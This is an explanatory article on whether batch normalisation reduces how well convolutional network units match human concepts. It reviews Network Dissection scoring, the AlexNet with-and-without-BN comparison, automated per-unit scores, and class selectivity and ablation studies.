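# Batch normalisation and the interpretability of convolutional units

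## Convolutional units, batch normalisation and how interpretability is scored

Batch normalisation (BN) is a layer that helps neural networks train faster and more reliably. It rescales the signals inside the network, giving each one a standard average and spread. Two researchers at Google introduced it in 2015, and it soon became a routine part of image classifiers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a possible drawback. They trained the same classifier with and without BN and counted the human concepts that its internal units matched. The version with BN matched fewer, at about equal accuracy. Whether that drop is real, why it would occur and whether anyone can reverse it all depend on what counts as a match.

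### Units and their activation maps

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers, each with a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results form the filter's activation map, a grid of numbers that are high where the input resembles the pattern the filter detects. A filter and its map together are called a unit, which engineers also call a channel or a feature map. AlexNet, an early image classifier that the MIT group used in many of its experiments, has 256 units in conv5, its fifth and last convolutional layer.

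Filters in the first layer take pixels as input, and filters in later layers take the previous layer's maps. In AlexNet, units that match colours and textures are the most common in the early layers, while conv5 has more units that match objects and parts of objects.

Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce classification errors, using only the labels of the final classes, so nothing specifies what an individual unit should detect. Researchers nevertheless repeatedly found units that behaved like detectors of familiar things, such as table lamps in a network that classifies places and bicycle wheels in one that classifies objects. If many units worked this way, a person could follow a network's intermediate steps by seeing which units are active. Bau and colleagues call such a representation disentangled, meaning that its separate variables correspond to separate, meaningful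 factors of the problem.

That is still a hope, and on the project page for their method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues call the observations "just a hint". In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for a unit to represent a concept. The unit must become active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the unit must change the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben finds the evidence weak for both conditions, and the MIT score measures only the first.

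### The batch normalisation computation

Networks learn from mini-batches, small groups of images that they process together before each adjustment of the weights. BN uses the whole group to rescale each image's signals. As Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) define it in *Batch Normalization*, the layer sits between the convolution and the nonlinear function and treats every channel separately:

1. Collect all the values of one channel, over every image in the mini-batch and every position in the map. With m images and a map of p by q positions, that makes m·p·q values.
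2. Compute their mean μ and their variance σ².
3. Standardise each value x: x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Apply a learned gain γ and a learned offset β: y = γx̂ + β. Each channel has one γ and one β, and training adjusts both along with the weights.

*Normalization Layers*, a section of an online deep-learning textbook, gives a small example. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have mean 5 and variance 5, so standardisation turns them into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The values 20, 40, 60 and 80 turn into the same four numbers, and so do 102, 104, 106 and 108, because standardisation removes the original scale and offset. The gain γ and offset β can restore them. If γ equals the channel's original standard deviation and β its original mean, the layer returns its input unchanged, so BN does not narrow the range of functions that a network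 can compute.

A trained network often has to classify one image at a time, and its output should not depend on which other images are in the batch. During training, the layer therefore keeps running averages of μ and σ², for example by adding nine tenths of the old average to one tenth of the new value after each mini-batch. At test time it uses the final averages instead of the batch statistics, so BN becomes a fixed multiplication and addition for each channel.

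Engineers use BN because it lets them train networks at higher learning rates. With BN, five times the original learning rate and some smaller changes, Ioffe and Szegedy matched an image classifier's original accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. Together with shortcut connections between layers, BN also made networks of more than a hundred layers practical. *Normalization Layers* notes that researchers still debate why BN works so well.

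Because BN normalises each channel separately, it does not remove correlations between channels. Ioffe and Szegedy considered full whitening, which would also remove these correlations, but judged that it required too much computation.

### Network Dissection

Researchers used to work out what a unit detects by looking at the images that activated it most and noting what those images had in common. This is slow and gives no number for comparing two networks. Network Dissection, the MIT group's procedure, replaces the human observer with a large set of labelled images. It treats each unit as a crude tool for outlining one concept in a picture and measures how good the outline is.

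The labelled images come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled dataset", which merges five earlier collections. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) count 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, people marked the exact pixels the concept occupies, but scene and texture labels cover whole images, and a program assigned the colour labels. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as cat, leg and black. Coverage is uneven, with an average of about 59,000 sample images per colour but only 38 per scene.

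Scoring needs no further training. The researchers run every Broden image through the network and record each unit's activation map. For each unit they then find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. Since a map is much coarser than the image, they enlarge it to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours. Every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold belongs to the unit's mask, M. The human-drawn mask for a concept is L. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two:

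IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars count pixels and the sums run over images x, so the score is one ratio for the whole dataset, not an average over images. The sums leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category, so that a unit is not penalised for firing on a texture in an image where nobody labelled textures.

Each unit takes the label of the concept with which it has the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's interpretability score is its number of unique detectors, which is how many distinct concepts at least one of its units detects, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the score.

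The total number of detectors can give a very different picture from the number of distinct objects they detect. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper from the same year, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled object photographs. AlexNet had 49 detectors for 21 different objects, while ResNet, a much deeper network, had 858 detectors for 75. ResNet therefore had more than 17 times as many detectors as AlexNet but covered less than four times as many objects.

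The threshold is set by rank, so multiplying all of a unit's values by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the same values in the top 0.5%. The fixed rescaling that BN performs at test time therefore cannot lower a unit's score merely by making its values smaller. If BN changes the score, it must do so mainly by changing what the units learn during training.

### How lenient the cut-off is

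Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, the mask for "dog" covers 150, and the two share 10. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 10 = 240 pixels, so the IoU is 10/240, or about 0.042, which is just enough for the unit to count as a dog detector. Yet 90 of the unit's 100 pixels lie outside any dog, and it misses 140 of the 150 dog pixels. If both masks covered 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels would be enough.

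Freiesleben complains that units supposed to represent concepts often match them only weakly. Arithmetically, this is true of units near the cut-off, but many units score higher. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project page, chosen to show the method at its best, have IoU values from about 0.06 to 0.29.

An IoU of 0.04 is well above chance. A mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels and is independent of the concept would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005, however common the concept. A passing unit scores at least eight times as high. Chance still plays some part, because each unit gets the best of 1,197 labels and some labels are based on few images.

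A unit with a low IoU can also be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a unit whose overlap with airplanes was only 9%. They tested whether its highest activation in each image passed a set threshold. This distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, on photographs from a dataset the network had never trained on. The unit responded to airplanes reliably but traced their outlines badly, which IoU penalises.

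The ranking of networks matters more for comparing them than the absolute number of units that pass. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off changes how many units pass in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable.

The choice of 0.5% has a larger effect on which concepts appear. A mask that small cannot reach a high IoU with a very large concept. Even if every pixel of the mask lay inside the concept, the IoU would fall below 0.04 once the concept covered more than about an eighth of the image. Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold and found that looser settings assign more units to colours, textures and large regions. In their examples, a unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses both match "brown" best at a loose threshold. Settings tighter than 0.5% miss some objects. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional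 Explanations* (2023) also varied the threshold, on 100 randomly chosen units, and found the same shift from objects to colours, though its analysis suggests that the larger masks alone do not explain it. A count of unique detectors therefore mainly reflects the strongest 0.5% of each unit's responses.

### Checking the labels against human judgement

The MIT group tested its automatic labels on AlexNet with paid raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The human labels came from an earlier study, in which three people each wrote a short phrase describing the image patches that most activated a unit. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one where the three disagreed. A unit counted as interpretable only if other raters judged its phrase valid. For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted, along with either the human phrase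 or the automatic label. They voted on whether it described most of the patches, without knowing which of the two they had.

| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Human labels judged descriptive | Automatic labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

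At conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. The gap is widest in the first layer, where Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that units detect. At conv5, the gap also varies with the type of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of automatic labels and 90% of human ones for object units, compared with 39% and 96% for texture units. For scene units, the automatic labels did slightly better, at 86% to 81%, but there were only 21 such units. Some disagreements are near misses, such as a conv4 unit that people labelled "horizontal lines" and the procedure labelled "crosswalk".

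The 71% applies only to the 194 units that people could already describe, so any labels the procedure gave the other 62 remain untested. The raters also saw only strongly activating images, so they could not tell when a label also fit images that don't activate the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs but not to bears or flamingos. Raters would give the label "animal" full marks because it fits every image that activates the unit. IoU also counts the images that fit the label but don't activate the unit, and in this example it gives "animal" 0.5 and "pet" 1.

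Oikarinen and colleagues turned the idea into two tests for 18 ways of scoring a label. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random, or added false ones until the concept had twice as many, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. The rating of top images never fell when they added false labels. IoU fell in about 94% of cases with missing labels and in more than 99% with extra ones, and was one of only five measures to pass. Another of the five, correlation with the full range of activations, picked out the right labels more reliably on units whose true function the researchers knew, probably because IoU first reduces every activation to high or low. On this evidence, IoU is a sounder basis for the MIT comparison than the human check that accompanied it.

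### Concepts that Broden lacks

The method can label a unit only with a concept from Broden's list. A unit that detects something people recognise but the dataset omits, such as "the corner of a room" (an example from Zhou and colleagues), counts as uninterpretable. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may also fail, because the nearest concept on the list is so much broader that the overlap is small. The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly. The count of unique detectors may favour large networks, but this doesn't affect a comparison between two networks that differ only in BN, since both have the same number of units. The limited list of concepts could still affect that comparison. If BN moved units from concepts on the list to equally clear concepts off it, the score would drop even though a person looking at the units would notice no loss.

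Later versions have loosened this limit. In 2020 Bau and colleagues replaced the human-drawn masks with those of a segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically, and this raised the number of concepts to 1,825. They also widened each unit's mask to the top 1% of activations but kept the cut-off at 0.04, so their counts are not directly comparable with those of 2017. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) drops the fixed list and allows labels that combine several concepts, such as "water or river". In one group of activations, its labels reached an average IoU of 0.184, compared with 0.192 for labels built on human annotations. In another group, the averages were 0.117 and 0.115 respectively.

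## Networks trained with and without batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues tested whether BN and other training conditions change how many concepts a network's units match. Their baseline was AlexNet trained on Places205, which contains 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as kitchen and coast. They trained it for 300,000 steps with 256 photographs per step, or about 32 passes through the dataset.

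### The AlexNet comparison

The group trained five variants of the baseline. Three were repeats that started from new random weights and ran for the same number of steps. The fourth was trained without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training and which AlexNet normally uses in the fully connected layers after its last convolution. The fifth had BN at every convolutional layer. They then ran Network Dissection on the networks and counted the detectors.

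| Variant | Change from the baseline | Accuracy | Reported effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | New random starting weights | About 50.0% each | Similar numbers, both total and unique |
| No dropout | No dropout in the fully connected layers | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| BN | BN at all five convolutional layers | 50.5% | Interpretability "seems to decrease" significantly |

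Accuracy here is the share of validation photographs for which the network's top prediction is correct. The BN network was half a percentage point more accurate than the repeats, so poor training can't explain its lower detector count.

The size of the drop can only be estimated from the height of bars in a chart, on a scale that runs to 200 for all detectors and to 100 for unique ones. Neither the 2017 paper nor the extended account by Zhou and colleagues gives the detector counts as numbers. The extended account describes the same variants with the same accuracies, so it is not a second trial.

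Elsewhere in the 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors generally did better, though much of this trend reflects a gap between networks trained on human labels and networks trained without them. The BN result does not fit this pattern, since accuracy on scenes rose slightly while the number of detectors fell. The group took it as a warning that accuracy is not the only property of a network worth measuring.

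### What one network with BN can show

The baseline and the repeats are four networks that differ only by chance, and their similar counts suggest that the random start matters little. A large gap between them and the BN network is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided that BN networks also vary little between random starts. The experiment can't test this because the group trained only one BN network.

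Rank alone is weak evidence here, because the BN network would come last among the five networks one time in five even if BN made no difference. If three BN networks had been trained and all had ranked below the four others, the probability of that result by chance would have been 1 in 35. The word "significantly" in the paper does not refer to a statistical test, and "seems to" describes the evidence fairly.

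The two kinds of network may also have been at different stages of training when the researchers counted their detectors. The description of the BN variant gives no learning rate or number of steps. BN speeds up learning, so the BN network may have been further along even if it ran for the same 300,000 steps as the others. The researchers did track the baseline for 2.4 million steps, eight times its usual training, and saw object and part detectors begin to appear at around 10,000 steps. Tracking the BN network in the same way would have shown whether it formed detectors and then lost them, or never formed them.

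The variant without dropout gained texture detectors and lost object detectors, a shift that a single total can hide. For BN, the text of both papers describes only the overall fall, not how it was divided among types of detector. A network that had lost mostly colour and texture detectors would differ from one that had lost its detectors for beds and cars, even if both had the same score.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond AlexNet and Places205. Networks trained on Places tend to have more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains several objects and recognising them helps to classify it. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet has fewer detectors even without batch normalisation, so adding it may remove fewer.

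Some of the same researchers later trained another AlexNet with BN at all five convolutional layers, using Places365, a related collection of 1.6 million photographs in 365 categories (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*). They again found similar accuracy with and without BN. They examined the BN network by ablation, setting a unit's output to zero and measuring which classes the network then recognised less accurately. But they published Network Dissection results only for a variant with extra dropout, in which a random half of the conv5 units were off in each training batch. That variant had far fewer interpretable units than the baseline and was 2% less accurate. Dropout, another common training technique, can therefore also lower the score. The 2018 paper did not repeat the 2017 count of detectors in a BN network.

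### The ranking of architectures

Another result in the same two papers seems to suggest the opposite. Bau and colleagues ranked architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, and ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, a very deep network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, and it ranked second. ResNet and DenseNet use BN throughout, while the original designs of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet do not use it.

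Both ResNets come before every VGG network in the 2017 chart, which suggests that their lead was large. This includes the ResNet trained on ImageNet, although that dataset tends to produce fewer detectors. A network with batch normalisation can clearly still have many units that match human concepts.

This doesn't contradict the AlexNet result, because the architectures differ in much more than BN. Suppose depth triples the number of detectors and BN then removes a third of them. The deep network with BN would still have twice as many as the shallow network without it. Separating the two effects would require a ResNet without BN, which neither paper includes. Networks that deep were hard to train without BN at the time.

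Both papers favour depth as the explanation. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, while the ResNet in the comparison has 152 layers in all. Zhou and colleagues found that units shift towards detecting objects in later layers, both in AlexNet and in the other architectures. They reasoned that later layers can combine the simpler patterns of earlier ones into more complex concepts. But they noted that the structure of individual layers also differs between architectures, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate even the effect of depth.

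The networks also differ in layer width, the number of units in a layer. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers and fed the average of each unit's map directly into the final classification. The new network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one but had many more detectors, both total and unique. Some of this gain may come from the other changes rather than the extra width.

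Increasing the number of units further, to 1,024 and 2,048, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that classifying scenes may require only a limited number of concepts. If the same holds for other architectures, ResNet's lead probably comes from more than its 2,048 units. Zhou and colleagues also tripled the number of units in the earlier layers, except the first. Accuracy was about half a percentage point higher than the standard AlexNet's, and the number of unique detectors rose in all the convolutional layers.

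Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units moves VGG, which has no BN, to first place. But this ratio favours narrow layers. A ResNet layer with 350 unique detectors among its 2,048 units has a ratio of 17%, which VGG-16 would match with 88. Broden has 1,197 concepts, so a layer of 2,048 units could never exceed 58%, while a layer of 512 could reach 100%.

Zhou and colleagues preferred the plain count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a network can detect. When the question is the effect of BN, the change in the ranking mainly shows how much a comparison between architectures depends on the choice of measure. The AlexNet pair avoids this problem because the two networks have equal layer sizes.

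### Later methods without a matched pair

No direct replication of the AlexNet comparison appears to have been published by late 2026. Researchers have since developed several new ways to score units, but have mostly applied them to existing networks. These networks usually use BN or another form of normalisation, and few studies include a matching network without it.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) scores individual units in four networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG-19 with BN but not the plain VGG-19. In that network, it scores units from a fully connected layer of 4,096 rather than a convolutional layer. The other three networks are a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, which do most of their processing without convolutional layers.

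*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures how well people understand units in vision foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. A pilot for that work gives an indication of how many units a test of BN might need. The researchers collected judgements on 80 units of one model, which gave an overall score of 0.5555, and then simulated smaller studies. The standard deviation of the score was about 0.029 with 10 units and about 0.014 with 30. Asking more questions about fewer units reduced the variation less than adding units did.

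If two networks behaved like this one, a comparison of 30 units from each would have an uncertainty of at least 0.02 (0.0142 × √2), so a gap smaller than about 0.04 would be hard to tell from noise. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports human scores for 767 units in nine models, an average of about 85 per model. That would be enough to detect a moderate effect of BN, but the nine models do not include a matched pair with and without BN.

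The choice of score could also change the answer, as it does for dropout. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automated measures of how clear a unit's concept is, how many concepts it mixes and how much units duplicate each other. In its experiments, dropout made concepts clearer but increased duplication. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had found that dropout in conv5 greatly reduced the number of interpretable units. The two experiments used different networks and setups, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that a drop in Network Dissection's count would also appear in another measure.

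One such measure could show what happened to the units that no longer count as detectors. Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, so a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts may not count as a detector even if both responses are easy to recognise. Gupta and Kumar (2025) look for such units in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They sort the 50 image patches that activate a unit most into two to five groups, and the unit scores high if the groups are well separated, correspond to different classes and have distinct descriptions in words. Scores were higher in the last block of a ResNet-50 than in the block before it. Comparing scores with and without BN could show whether BN makes units vaguer or gives them several clear meanings, but this ResNet-50 has no counterpart trained without BN.

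*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does not depend on Broden's fixed list of concepts. It assigns each unit a word from any list the researcher supplies, using any collection of images and no human-drawn masks. Researchers could therefore use it to check whether a BN network's unlabelled units match concepts that Broden lacks. No study seems to have used it on a pair of networks with and without BN.

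Existing direct comparisons of networks with and without BN don't score what units mean. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) measures sparsity (how few units are active at once) and how images cluster inside the network, but neither is a substitute for such a score. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether units that activate more rarely are easier for people to understand and found no meaningful relation.

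### Four VGG pairs in an automated study

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) comes closest to a replication. It scores more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, including VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, each with and without BN. Nobody has published the scores for these VGG models pair by pair. The paper prints average scores for only a few models, none of them these eight. The companion site, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows the models' averages in an interactive plot.

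The score automates a test for people. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new images follow, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the unit more. If people usually succeed, the examples have told them what the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to a human. For each new image, they subtract its average similarity to the weak examples from its average similarity to the strong ones. Writing Δ₊ for the result for the correct image and Δ₋ for the other, the probability of a right choice is

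p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to human answers. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. Guessing gives 0.5.

The score's correlation with human results across individual units was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the score to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest to interpret, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. Unlike Network Dissection, the score needs no list of concepts. It also doesn't measure variety, so a layer in which every unit detected dogs could score very highly.

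Scoring all the units of a model took, on average, less than an hour on one graphics processor. The four VGG comparisons would therefore take very little computing time, and they would extend the evidence to a second architecture and to ImageNet. Each would still compare a single pair of networks, with no repeats to measure how much the score varies by chance.

In one published comparison, units in convolutional layers scored slightly higher than units in BN layers, averaged over many models. This compares layers inside finished networks, not networks trained with and without BN. The formula also shows why BN's own arithmetic can't produce the gap. Zimmermann and colleagues represent a convolutional unit by the average of its activation map. At test time BN multiplies this average by one constant and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, the images keep their order, so the strong and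 weak examples stay the same. If it is negative, the strong and weak images swap, which turns Δ₊ into −Δ₋ and Δ₋ into −Δ₊ and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

A convolutional layer and a BN layer directly after it should therefore get the same score. The small gap in the averages must come from something else, such as networks that place BN before the convolution or have convolutions without BN.

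The models with the best combinations of accuracy and score also leave the effect of BN unclear. One is a ResNet-50 that replaces BN with group normalisation, which standardises groups of channels within a single image rather than across the batch. It scored 0.901 at 81.22% accuracy. A ResNet-34 with BN scored 0.904, but at only 72.97% accuracy. The study also included a ResNet-50 with BN whose name carries the same training-recipe label as the group-normalised one. Comparing these two ResNet-50s would help show how the two kinds of normalisation differ, but the paper does not print the BN model's score.

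Even with all the scores, differences in accuracy could complicate a comparison within a VGG pair. Across the 835 models, better ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. If the BN version were also more accurate, some of the gap might come from whatever links accuracy to the score in general. That link depends on the measure, since the smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower in the SemanticLens experiments.

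Interpretability also depends on the stage of training. When Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 over 100 passes through ImageNet, its average interpretability score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. A BN network that learns faster could therefore score lower than one without BN after the same number of steps because it is further along in learning. Comparing the two at equal accuracy as well as at equal numbers of steps would help to separate this from a lasting effect of BN.

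## Ablation and class selectivity experiments

The result of the AlexNet comparison depends partly on Broden's list of concepts, but other experiments use only the classes that a network learns to recognise, such as "frog" or "bedroom". Some measure how strongly each unit prefers one class, and others remove units and record which classes the network then gets wrong. Both methods have revealed differences between networks with and without BN, but researchers disagree about whether these differences concern interpretability.

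### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index that neuroscientists use for brain cells. For each image, they average a unit's activation map to a single number. They then average these numbers over all the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean for all the other classes, then

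selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. A unit that averages 6 on frogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with a selectivity of 0.9 responds 19 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest.

Adding a constant to all of a unit's values changes the index, although doubling them does not. If the frog unit's values all rose by 2, its averages would be 8 and 4 and its selectivity would drop to 4/12, or 0.33. Its Network Dissection label would stay the same because it depends only on rank. Selectivity can therefore fall only because a unit has become more active on every image. This matters for BN because it sets the average level of every channel before the nonlinear function.

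### Cumulative ablation with and without BN

Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know what distinguishes networks that generalise to new images from networks that only memorise their training data. They studied a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

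In their main test, cumulative ablation, they set units to zero one after another in random order and tracked the network's accuracy as it fell towards chance. The faster it falls, the more the network relies on what they call single directions, which are individual units or fixed combinations of units. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct ones. They also trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, and the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

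The researchers trained four CIFAR-10 networks with BN and four without, then ablated each network's units in ten random orders. The networks with BN were "consistently and substantially more robust" to ablation. Many units in the networks without BN were highly selective for one class, while selectivity was much lower with BN. These results are firmer evidence than the AlexNet comparison, which had only one BN network, but they concern a different property and a simpler task.

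The networks without BN also contained dead units, which never activate. These count as having a selectivity of 0, so they can't explain why selectivity was higher without BN. They may explain part of the ablation result, because a network with fewer working units depends more on each of them.

Morcos and colleagues also found that BN increased mutual information, which measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about an image's class. At first this seems to contradict the drop in selectivity, since one might expect a less selective unit to carry less information about the class.

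### Why selectivity can fall while information rises

A simplified example with CIFAR-10 shows how both can happen. Six of its ten classes are animals. Suppose that all ten classes are equally common and that each unit is either fully on or fully off for every image in a class.

| Classes that activate the unit | Selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| All six kinds of animal | 0.29 | 0.97 bits |
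| Cats, frogs, horses, ships, trucks and airplanes | 0.29 | 0.97 bits |

When the frog unit is on, the image must show a frog, but the unit is off for nine images out of ten, which leaves nine possible classes. The animal unit never identifies a single class, but it always rules out at least four. On average, it gives about twice as much information about the class as the frog unit, although its selectivity is less than a third as high.

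The last two units have identical scores, but a person would easily understand the animal unit and struggle to name what the other detects. Neither measure can show whether BN made units respond to broader but equally clear concepts or to mixtures of unrelated things.

### Damage to individual classes

Morcos and colleagues then tested whether selective units matter more to the network. In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units mattered less, though the correlation came mostly from the early layers. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

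These results concern performance over all classes together. In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues looked at each class separately and found much larger effects. One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on Places365 responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 200 test images in each of 365 classes, a loss of 0.2 points is about 146 images. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 76 of these, about half the net loss.

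Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed an earlier study's finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much its ablation lowers overall accuracy. But they also found that ablating more selective units caused a larger drop in the class each unit affected most, so the two studies are compatible.

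To compare training methods, Zhou and colleagues measured the largest drop in accuracy that removing each unit caused in any class, then plotted these drops in sorted order. The AlexNet with BN at all five convolutional layers had a flatter curve than the baseline, so removing one unit tended to do less damage to any single class. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 result that information about a class depends less on individual units with BN.

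The researchers treat a flatter curve as a sign that units are less interpretable. Their evidence is the dropout variant, which had a much flatter conv5 curve and fewer interpretable units. They did not publish a count of interpretable units for the BN network, and dropout and BN may both flatten the curve but affect concepts differently.

Freiesleben is not convinced that even the class-level damage is large. He puts the average loss at about 8% and treats the 50-point case as an extreme. He also notes that up to 37 units in a ResNet match the concept "airplane", and expects that removing all of them would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes.

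In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on Places365 and measured how well the network could tell one class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important reduced it to 53.5%. Overall accuracy across the 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

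The same happened with other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on it, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Small groups of units can therefore be essential for recognising a class even when each unit alone seems dispensable. This weakens Freiesleben's objection but doesn't settle it, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by their concept labels. Removing every unit labelled "airplane" would be a more direct test.

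### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows how well a trained network performs without a unit that was present throughout training. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units during training. Several units may also perform the same function, so removing one has little effect even if that function is important.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by controlling selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

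loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The experiments used 20 networks for each setting of α. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
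| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity harmed performance in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested significantly lowered accuracy, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25%.

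Penalising class selectivity in single units might only move it to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the rotation of its units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity rather than just moving it.

For BN, the results imply that a drop in selectivity need not reduce accuracy and can even accompany a gain, which fits the AlexNet result. But the networks in this experiment all contain BN already, so it shows the effect of pushing selectivity below the level that BN networks normally reach, not the effect of adding BN. BN may help for entirely different reasons and lower selectivity only as a side effect.

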